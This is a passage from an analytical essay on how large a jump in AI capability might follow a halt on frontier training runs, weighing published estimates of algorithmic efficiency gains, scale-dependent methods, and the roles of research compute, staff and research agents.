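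Repeating a training run is far easier than doing it the first time. GPT-4 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, but Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that one of the GPT-4.5 engineers thought five to ten people could now rebuild it. A company coming out of a halt could probably train a model of the old size with its new algorithms fairly soon, but a run ten times larger would be a new engineering project. Such practical difficulties limit the training-compute factor much more than the algorithm factor. After a very long halt, even repeating the old run might be hard, since many of the people who knew how to do it would have left.

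Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. A data centre that draws more than a gigawatt can take two years to build, as at a campus in Abilene, Texas, or four to five, as Meta expects for its Hyperion site. Companies that stopped building during the halt would face these delays afterwards, but if they kept building to serve customers, much of the capacity would already exist when training resumed.

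OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows how a restart can go when a company still has the same staff, chips and plans. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards took substantial engineering work. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads the company's alignment research, saying after the two-week pause that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". Even so, the largest run resumed within weeks. Restarting after a halt of years would take longer, though a company that knew the end date could do much of the preparation in advance.

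Such delays mostly postpone the jump. They make it smaller only if the company uses the time for intermediate training runs, and a company afraid of its rivals might skip them.

### Halts that don't end suddenly

A jump would happen only if large runs became legal again or somebody evaded the limit. Stein-Perlman thinks a ceiling on training could plausibly disappear suddenly, though this is far from inevitable. The law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in a panic about a foreign rival's progress. He suggests planning the end in advance, for example by raising the ceiling gradually.

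Heninger thinks a halt is unlikely to end suddenly. Governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to expire, and it will be defending the status quo against an industry with less money than before. Bans that do end often leave restrictions behind. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Other temporary measures become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out.

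His argument fits some halts on AI training better than others. A company that can still sell its existing models would keep its money and influence, and it could lobby for an early end. An agreement between rival states also needs each state's continued consent. Japan left the naval treaty system when the limits became inconvenient, and an AI agreement could collapse in the same way.

Fear of the jump might prolong a halt. The longer a halt lasts, the larger the jump officials can expect when it ends, and the more reason they have to extend it or raise the limit very slowly. If developers meanwhile reached dangerous capabilities under the limit, as Barnett fears, the halt would have failed without a jump, before anyone lifted it.

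## How fast training algorithms improve

The size of the overhang depends heavily on how much training algorithms improve during a halt, however the halt ends. Published estimates of the annual improvement range from about 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to 60-fold. After two years of improvement at the lower rate, a developer would need a little under half the compute for the same result, compared with 1/3,600 of the compute at the higher rate.

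The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things as algorithmic progress and infer it in different ways from limited data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that training compute figures are uncertain for models released since 2024, which are the most relevant to a future halt.

### Two ways of measuring progress

When a developer releases a better model, it has usually both changed its algorithms and increased its compute. Separating the two effects cleanly would require training a model with the old algorithms and the new amount of compute. That would cost as much as a frontier run and produce an inferior model, so researchers mostly work from existing models.

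Their main method counts as progress whatever rise in capability compute does not explain. They start with a family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, which one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. The family shows how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express this as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

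Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises over a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(rise in b ÷ k). On average, k was 0.168 across three Llama families, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so algorithms became about six times as efficient each year.

Small errors in k greatly change the estimated rate of algorithmic improvement because k is in an exponent. Llama 2 alone gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual improvement, while Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold improvement. The less capability extra compute seems to add, the more of the observed gain is attributed to algorithms. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from compute, and they trust that result less.

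The direct method, which does not require k, is to choose a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, performed better and used roughly a tenth of the compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year.

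This method can produce absurd results over short intervals. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold (5^12) over a year. More likely, xAI used more compute than it needed.

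### Estimates for pretraining

The longest record, from pretraining, suggests that efficiency has risen about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They took a known equation that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights and amount of training data, changed it so that each weight and each piece of data counts for more every year, and fitted it to the results.

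After testing about 90 versions of the equation, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They also tested whether the pace had changed by comparing progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017. They found little difference for the other dates, but the test was too weak to detect a modest change.

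The method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Separating algorithms from compute is also difficult, because both improved over the same years. Extrapolating the estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but the researchers found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. One reason is that probably nobody trained enormous models with the early methods, so there is little to compare the newer models with.

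Anson Ho, a lead author, has since described a more damaging objection from Parker Whitfill, who studies the same question. The equation wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated progress faster, or as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI now lists the 2024 result with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, calculated from updated data.

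Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since 2019, about 2.5-fold a year. Their figure doesn't depend on an estimate of k, because it compares every later method with the same target, GPT-2's prediction error. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured gains depend on the size of the training run.

Other estimates are also near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong post, compares Epoch AI's eight-month halving time with Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year and a study of AI prices that found about threefold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was guessing and the price study concerns the cost of running finished models, which can fall without training becoming any cheaper.

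### Estimates that include post-training

Figures for pretraining leave out much of the recent improvement. The clearest example is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics questions by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

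Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to capture such gains by measuring capability with METR's time horizon. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, doubling the compute made the time horizon about 37% longer. At that rate, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to double time horizons every seven months, as happened from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better algorithms. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, and they advise caution because the estimate relies on only two model families.

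The *Rosetta Stone* paper bases its sixfold estimate on a broader measure of capability, which combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across the three Llama families, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

They also tried other ways of analysing the data:

- When they estimated k from all the models at once, they got 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which leading models they followed. They expect this approach to give figures that are too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it credits compute with some of the work of algorithms.
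- When they kept the original k but followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got ninefold.
- A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold.
- Direct comparisons at ten levels of capability had a median of about tenfold and ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. The researchers consider these less reliable than their main estimate.

One group with one collection of benchmark results could therefore have reported anything from about 3 to 20, before allowing for statistical error.

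Developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which could exaggerate the measured progress. To check this, the researchers compared scores on benchmarks that AI companies report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models did slightly better on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Ho reviewed all this work for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that algorithms for the whole of training improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He doubts that several different approaches point to rapid progress by coincidence, but he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. Too little is public about post-training compute to establish a trend, so even estimates that include post-training mostly reflect pretraining.

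One of Ho's examples points to a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about the same amount of training compute. Ho calculates that this is a 2-fold to 5-fold improvement a year.

The higher estimates may also reflect an unusual period. Much of the benchmark data comes from 2023 to 2025, when reasoning models arrived, and Ho thinks progress may have accelerated with the growth of post-training. If the shift to reasoning models was a single large step, a tenfold rate would continue through a long halt only if researchers kept finding similar steps.

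### Catching up with existing models

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher at MIRI. He led the drafting of a proposed treaty that would restrict AI research, and concluded that the threefold rate used in it was too low. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score thresholds, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the minimum compute fell.

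For the median threshold, the training compute needed fell 16-fold each year. An average that put more weight on the thresholds he considered more informative gave about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, he estimates 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 FLOP run after about a year and a half instead of four years.

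Estimates ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the threshold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter argued that the high figures came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that the two models didn't drive the results, but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models do more computation every time someone uses them, which can partly explain why they seem to need little training compute.

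Even so, when Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall 20-fold in the following year, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold. Their predictions of what the method would show were fairly close, though they disagreed about whether it measured the right thing.

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms raise the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers have to guess what the old algorithms would have achieved at a scale where nobody used them.

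Catching up can be much faster because a developer can learn from a model that already has the capability. One way is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the early language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Developers can also have a strong model write training material for a weaker one. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so the stronger model's contribution appears as an improvement in algorithms.

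Distillation reduces the training compute needed to match the teacher model, but it doesn't let anyone surpass the best existing model with the same compute. The main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes models that the researchers believed were distilled, because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and distillation also uses compute spent elsewhere. Including those models only lowered the estimate from sixfold to fivefold, but this doesn't show that distillation has little effect, because companies often don't disclose whether they used it.

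### Which rate fits a halt

| Estimate | Period | Stage of training | Annual rise in efficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-2's prediction error | 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | None given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Whole, but mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
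| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | Mostly 2023–2025 | Whole, but mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparisons | Mostly 2023–2025 | Whole, but mostly pretraining | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Recent years | Whole | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 2023–2025 | Whole, but mostly pretraining | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |

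The jump depends on progress at the frontier. The first large run after a halt would aim for capabilities that no existing model has, so its developer would have no stronger model to imitate. Smaller developers would also have no new frontier models to copy during the halt. Rates of 20-fold or 60-fold were recorded while new frontier models were appearing every few months, so they probably overstate the algorithm factor of the jump.

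Catch-up progress would matter more for what happened during the halt. The strongest models trained before it would still be available, and developers could use them to make small models that approached the same level without exceeding the limit. Barnett worries about this danger. Once the small models matched the old frontier, however, further gains would have to come from something other than copying.

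Scher's results weakly suggest that catch-up progress slows with time. The three thresholds he followed for more than two years gave rates between 9-fold and 16-fold, while those he followed for roughly seven months to a year gave rates between 16-fold and 30,000-fold. Random error has a larger effect over short periods, so the pattern may mean nothing, but we would also expect it if developers made the easiest efficiency gains soon after a new capability appeared.

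Some of the gains from better data don't depend on copying a stronger model. Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain a tenfold annual rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a million-fold gain between them, but their designs don't look different enough to explain it. He thinks much of the improvement came from filtering training text, mixing it better and generating synthetic data for particular tasks. Developers could continue all of this during a halt, using existing models for much of it, and at least some of it would help a larger run afterwards. None of the estimates separates this kind of data work from copying a stronger model.

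The estimates between about 3-fold and 10-fold a year are therefore a better starting point for analyzing a halt than the catch-up figures. The lower end rests on a longer record but mostly leaves out post-training. The upper end includes post-training but may be too high, because Ho reached his tenfold guess after a review that included Scher's catch-up estimate. Over two years, efficiency would rise ninefold at the lower rate and 100-fold at the higher one.

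Ho and colleagues (2025) also express the rate as a gain in capability. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed fixed, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. At that pace, a developer whose first training run after a halt was no larger than its last run before the halt would still achieve a little over half the progress it would have made without the halt.

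All these figures come from years in which companies were rapidly increasing their research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Applying any of the published rates of algorithmic improvement to a halt assumes either that research effort would keep growing at roughly that pace or that research agents would make up for the slower growth.

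## How much algorithmic progress needs large training runs

Most published rates of algorithmic progress depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. If some methods help mainly in large runs, developers could not get their full benefit until a halt ended. If researchers also need large runs to discover such methods, a halt would slow discovery too. So far, the evidence that benefits depend on scale is stronger than the evidence that discovery does.

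### The same methods at different scales

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, often an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. No single change to the transformer doubled its efficiency. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, made it 1.17 times as efficient.

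The gains also overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, four improvements that developers adopted after 2017 should together have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but a model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as a model with none. The researchers compare measuring an improvement separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. An estimate of an overhang that multiplies the gains from separate experiments could be too high for the same reason.

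Next, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million weights. Some prediction error is unavoidable, because no model can always guess the next word. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute developers were using in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77-fold. By contrast, a transformer without the four later improvements gained from scale almost as quickly as one with them, so those improvements helped about as much at every size.

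The researchers found one other change whose value depends on scale. Developers have to divide compute between making the model larger and training it on more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for doing this in 2020, and the study that introduced the Chinchilla model recommended using more data in 2022. The two rules give similar results in fairly small runs but different results in large ones.

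Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. At that size, all the changes they considered make training 3,360 times as efficient as in 2012, a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the research as showing gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The figures vary with the sizes compared and the version of the paper, but progress is much slower for small runs in every case.

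These totals are very uncertain because the experiments were tens of thousands of times smaller than the runs they were used to describe. If the measured difference in how the two designs respond to scale were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The researchers also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study didn't test improvements in data, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

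Some of what Gundlach and colleagues left out may depend on scale even more. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies find that the gain grows with compute, with one estimating sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Tillman, who wrote the essay, suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. But nobody has measured this as cleanly as the gains in pretraining. The benefits of data filtering, by contrast, may shrink as runs get larger.

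A halt would freeze runs near today's frontier, far above 10^16 FLOP, so the rate at which efficiency improves when compute stays fixed at a given level is a better guide than the rate for tiny runs. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought reports a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute rises as it did historically, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. Without a comparable invention, progress at fixed compute would be much slower, and nobody can predict whether one would appear during a halt.

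### Methods that wait for compute

Gains that depend on scale could accumulate during a halt without making models any better. Cunningham and colleagues show this with two simple models in an appendix. The usual way to infer algorithmic progress assumes that

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is a measure of capability that would rise in line with compute if algorithms never improved. C therefore corresponds to effective compute. They contrast this with an extreme case in which

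C = min(A, T) × T

min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, developers need more compute to benefit from them.

Suppose A and T are both 100 in the last large run before a halt, so C is 10,000 in both models. During the halt, researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 100. The table shows the jump for different amounts of compute in the first run after the halt.

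| Training compute in the first run | Jump if C = A × T | Jump if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (unchanged) | 10-fold | None |
| 200 | 20-fold | 4-fold |
| 400 | 40-fold | 16-fold |
| 800 | 80-fold | 64-fold |
| 1,600 | 160-fold | 160-fold |

In the extreme model, the tenfold improvement in algorithms has no effect if T stays at 100 and has its full effect if T rises to 1,600. Without any research during the halt, 16 times the compute would have produced a 16-fold jump in either model. The other factor of ten comes from algorithms that researchers developed during the halt, when they had no large run to use them in.

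Ending a halt by raising the limit gradually would spread out the algorithmic gains much better if they depended on scale. If the authorities doubled the limit each time, the usual model would give a 20-fold jump at the first step and twofold jumps after that, while the extreme model would give fourfold jumps at each of the first three steps and a 2.5-fold jump at the fourth.

In the extreme model, the overhang would also be hard to see. Models trained at the limit would stop improving whether research had stalled or researchers had found methods that would give a tenfold gain above the limit. An official who saw several years of flat results might wrongly conclude that it was safe to lift the limit all at once.

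Reality probably lies between the two models. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas in the extreme model a tenfold increase in compute can bring a tenfold gain from algorithms. The transformer was also better in the smallest runs, so researchers who discovered something similar during a halt could use it immediately and would gain more from it once larger runs resumed. Cunningham and colleagues regard the MIT results as conclusive evidence that the usual model is wrong. The results do show that the usual model's assumption can fail, but most of the evidence comes from one design change, so we can't infer much from it about how often future methods would behave the same way.

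Forethought concludes that if most improvements depend on scale, a limit on the size of runs is more effective than people thought, and there is less need to ban research as Scher and colleagues propose. But it also concludes that algorithms become harder to hold back once runs start growing. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would soon notice. A method that makes training three times as efficient today might make it 100 times as efficient in a much larger run, and larger runs may reveal methods that don't work at all at today's sizes. So a halt that succeeded in holding back progress could still end in a large jump, followed by a period of unusually fast discovery.

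Cunningham and colleagues offer a different explanation for the MIT results. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a limit they expected to last, they would have little reason to look for methods that need more compute than the limit allows, and no way to test them. They might instead learn to get much more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Capability would then keep rising under the limit, and there would be fewer unused improvements to apply when large runs resumed. This seems more likely in a halt with no end date. If companies knew that large runs would be legal again in two years, they would have good reason to prepare for them.

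### What it takes to discover a method

Developers may need a large run to benefit fully from a method but only a small one to discover it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. He chose the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from three earlier models in the same families, because Meta and DeepSeek had published unusually detailed accounts of their training methods.

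For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the chips. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so checking the results didn't require training a model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. The paper on ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

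Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations it took to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. These limits are much stricter than a halt on frontier training, because they apply to all the experiments in a project, whereas a halt would limit only the size of each run.

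Barnett's figures don't show the minimum compute needed for each innovation. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and other researchers may have used far more compute to confirm that a method works at scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also excluded post-training and had no access to the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

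The most important weakness in Barnett's analysis is that he counted innovations without weighting them by the gains they produced, so the transformer counts the same as a minor refinement. If the half that needed more compute produced most of the gains, a compute limit would have slowed progress much more than his figures suggest. But the MIT researchers attribute 72% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which was developed on hardware with about a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s. In this case, weighting the innovations would strengthen Barnett's conclusion.

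Later researchers found that the Kaplan rule was wrong partly because Kaplan's team had relied on models that were too small. During a halt, researchers could still study models up to the size limit, but they probably wouldn't notice a similar mistake about larger runs until those runs resumed. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms may perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers would probably discard them after small tests.

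Among algorithmic innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total used per innovation also rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the chips used rose about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the increase. If compute and chip capacity kept growing at these rates, a typical project in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Developers used 10 to 100 times those amounts to train frontier models in 2025, so a ban on only the largest runs would still allow most such projects. A limit on all research compute at that level might slow progress considerably.

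### Experiments, people and chips

Researchers run many more experiments than they publish. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Cunningham and colleagues say the other 90% went to experiments, and they cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models. The estimate for OpenAI excludes the compute it used to run its products, and little is known about what the experiments were.

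If these proportions held during a halt, banning final runs would free only a tenth of a company's research compute, enough to increase experimental compute by about 11%. A halt would therefore add little to research directly, but most of the existing work could continue. The halt's effect on research would depend on how many experiments were large, since a strict limit would also forbid test runs like those that preceded GPT-4.5.

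A company short of experimental compute might make up for it with more researchers or research agents, who could design experiments more carefully and choose better ideas to test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected estimates of wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. From these they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from labour to compute when compute becomes relatively cheaper. A value above 1 means labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, and vice versa. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

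Whitfill and Wu's results depend on what counts as compute. Over the decade they studied, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee. If every operation is equally useful for research, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, so researchers could replace compute fairly easily. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the current frontier model. The cost of those experiments rose faster than wages because frontier models grew quickly. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of −0.10 after allowing for this. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace compute at all.

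The data aren't good enough to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied it to every company in every year. This assumes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. By You's estimate, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and labour complements.

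If researchers need frontier-sized experiments, a halt could make compute less of a bottleneck, because the largest permitted run would stay the same size while companies kept buying chips. If research compute tripled each year, a company could run 27 times as many experiments of that size after three years. These experiments would help researchers find better methods for models of that size, but researchers might still not know which methods would work in the much larger run after the halt. A limit well below the frontier would prevent these experiments.

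Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck. In their model, the pace of discovery rises with experimental compute and falls as ideas become harder to find. After some time,

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth rate of experimental compute

where r is the return to research effort. They use an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, so doubling experimental compute would eventually almost double algorithmic efficiency. It follows that if all of a company's compute grew half as fast, its models' time horizons would also grow half as fast. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, to a reduction of about 45%.

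A halt on large runs stops the growth of training compute but not of experimental compute. In this model, algorithmic efficiency would therefore continue to rise at its old pace, and the algorithm factor of the jump would be as large as if there had been no halt. If experimental compute stopped growing too, efficiency would rise much more slowly. In the version of the model that includes researchers, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year and people account for about two-thirds of research effort. Those figures imply that efficiency would rise about 1.35-fold a year, or 2.5-fold over three years, compared with 27-fold if it rose threefold a year.

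This comparison assumes that compute growth caused the past growth in algorithmic efficiency. Companies increased both compute and staff from 2019 to 2025 while efficiency rose, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record. The model also assumes that C depends only on A × T, which the MIT results call into question. Even so, the model shows that a halt would have to restrict experiments, or the purchase of chips for them, to shrink the algorithm factor much.

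### Measurements that would help

The most useful test would be for a company to take the complete training methods it used in 2022, 2024 and 2026 and apply each one at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute of its largest run. If the newer methods saved the same proportion of compute at every size, the usual model would be roughly right. If the savings grew with size, the results would show how quickly they grew and how much of the recent progress a limit on the size of training runs would keep out of reach. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of this kind. The tests would be expensive, but much cheaper than repeating a frontier run, and a company could do most of the work even during a halt.

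Companies that kept records of their small tests may already have relevant evidence. They could compare the compute they expected each method to save with the compute it saved in a large run. Consistently smaller savings than expected would suggest that gains from small experiments partly disappear at scale, while consistently larger savings would suggest that researchers underestimate methods that depend on scale. The comparison would be imperfect because companies introduce many changes at once and drop some methods before the final run.

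Companies could test whether people can replace compute by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help very little, compute is probably the bottleneck. Managers' guesses could be wrong, but even a rough survey would add evidence to an estimate that now rests on 27 data points.

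Weighting the innovations Barnett studied by how much compute each one saves would show whether discoveries made with little compute matter as much as those that needed a lot. If companies published how they divide experimental compute between small tests and runs close to frontier size, regulators could estimate how much research a limit would stop before adopting it.

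## How much research agents would speed up the work

During a halt on large training runs, companies could put as many research agents to work on algorithms as their chips could run. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites estimates that automating this research would at first make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and calls them very speculative. Researchers use up the easier ideas, and the remaining ones take more work, so if efficiency normally triples every year, research that starts out ten times as fast will not raise it by 3^10, or 59,000-fold, in the next year.

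### The research production function

The usual way to allow for this comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and c is a constant that makes the units match. The exponent λ measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to extra effort at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a 1% improvement always takes the same effort. If both exponents are 1, a 1% improvement takes twice as much effort once efficiency has doubled.

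Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate. Writing R₀ and A₀ for effort and efficiency at the start, and g for the growth rate at the start, removes the constant:

growth rate of A = g × (R/R₀)^λ × (A/A₀)^(−β)

More effort raises the growth rate, and past success lowers it. Solving the equation for A gives the total gain after t years:

A(t)/A₀ = [1 + β·g·∫(R/R₀)^λ ds]^(1/β)

The integral from 0 to t adds up all the effort during the period. If λ is 1, the total is in years of work at the starting pace, so two years at five times the starting effort count as ten.

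Suppose both exponents are 1 and efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, which makes g about 1.1. If effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there, efficiency rises 12-fold in the first year. Efficiency grows ten times as fast at first, but its growth rate falls back to the old rate after about ten months, when efficiency has risen tenfold. If effort stayed constant instead, efficiency would only double in the first year, because its past tripling depended on growing effort.

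Over a long period, the ratio λ/β matters most. This ratio, the return to research effort, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% rise in effort.

### Estimating the return

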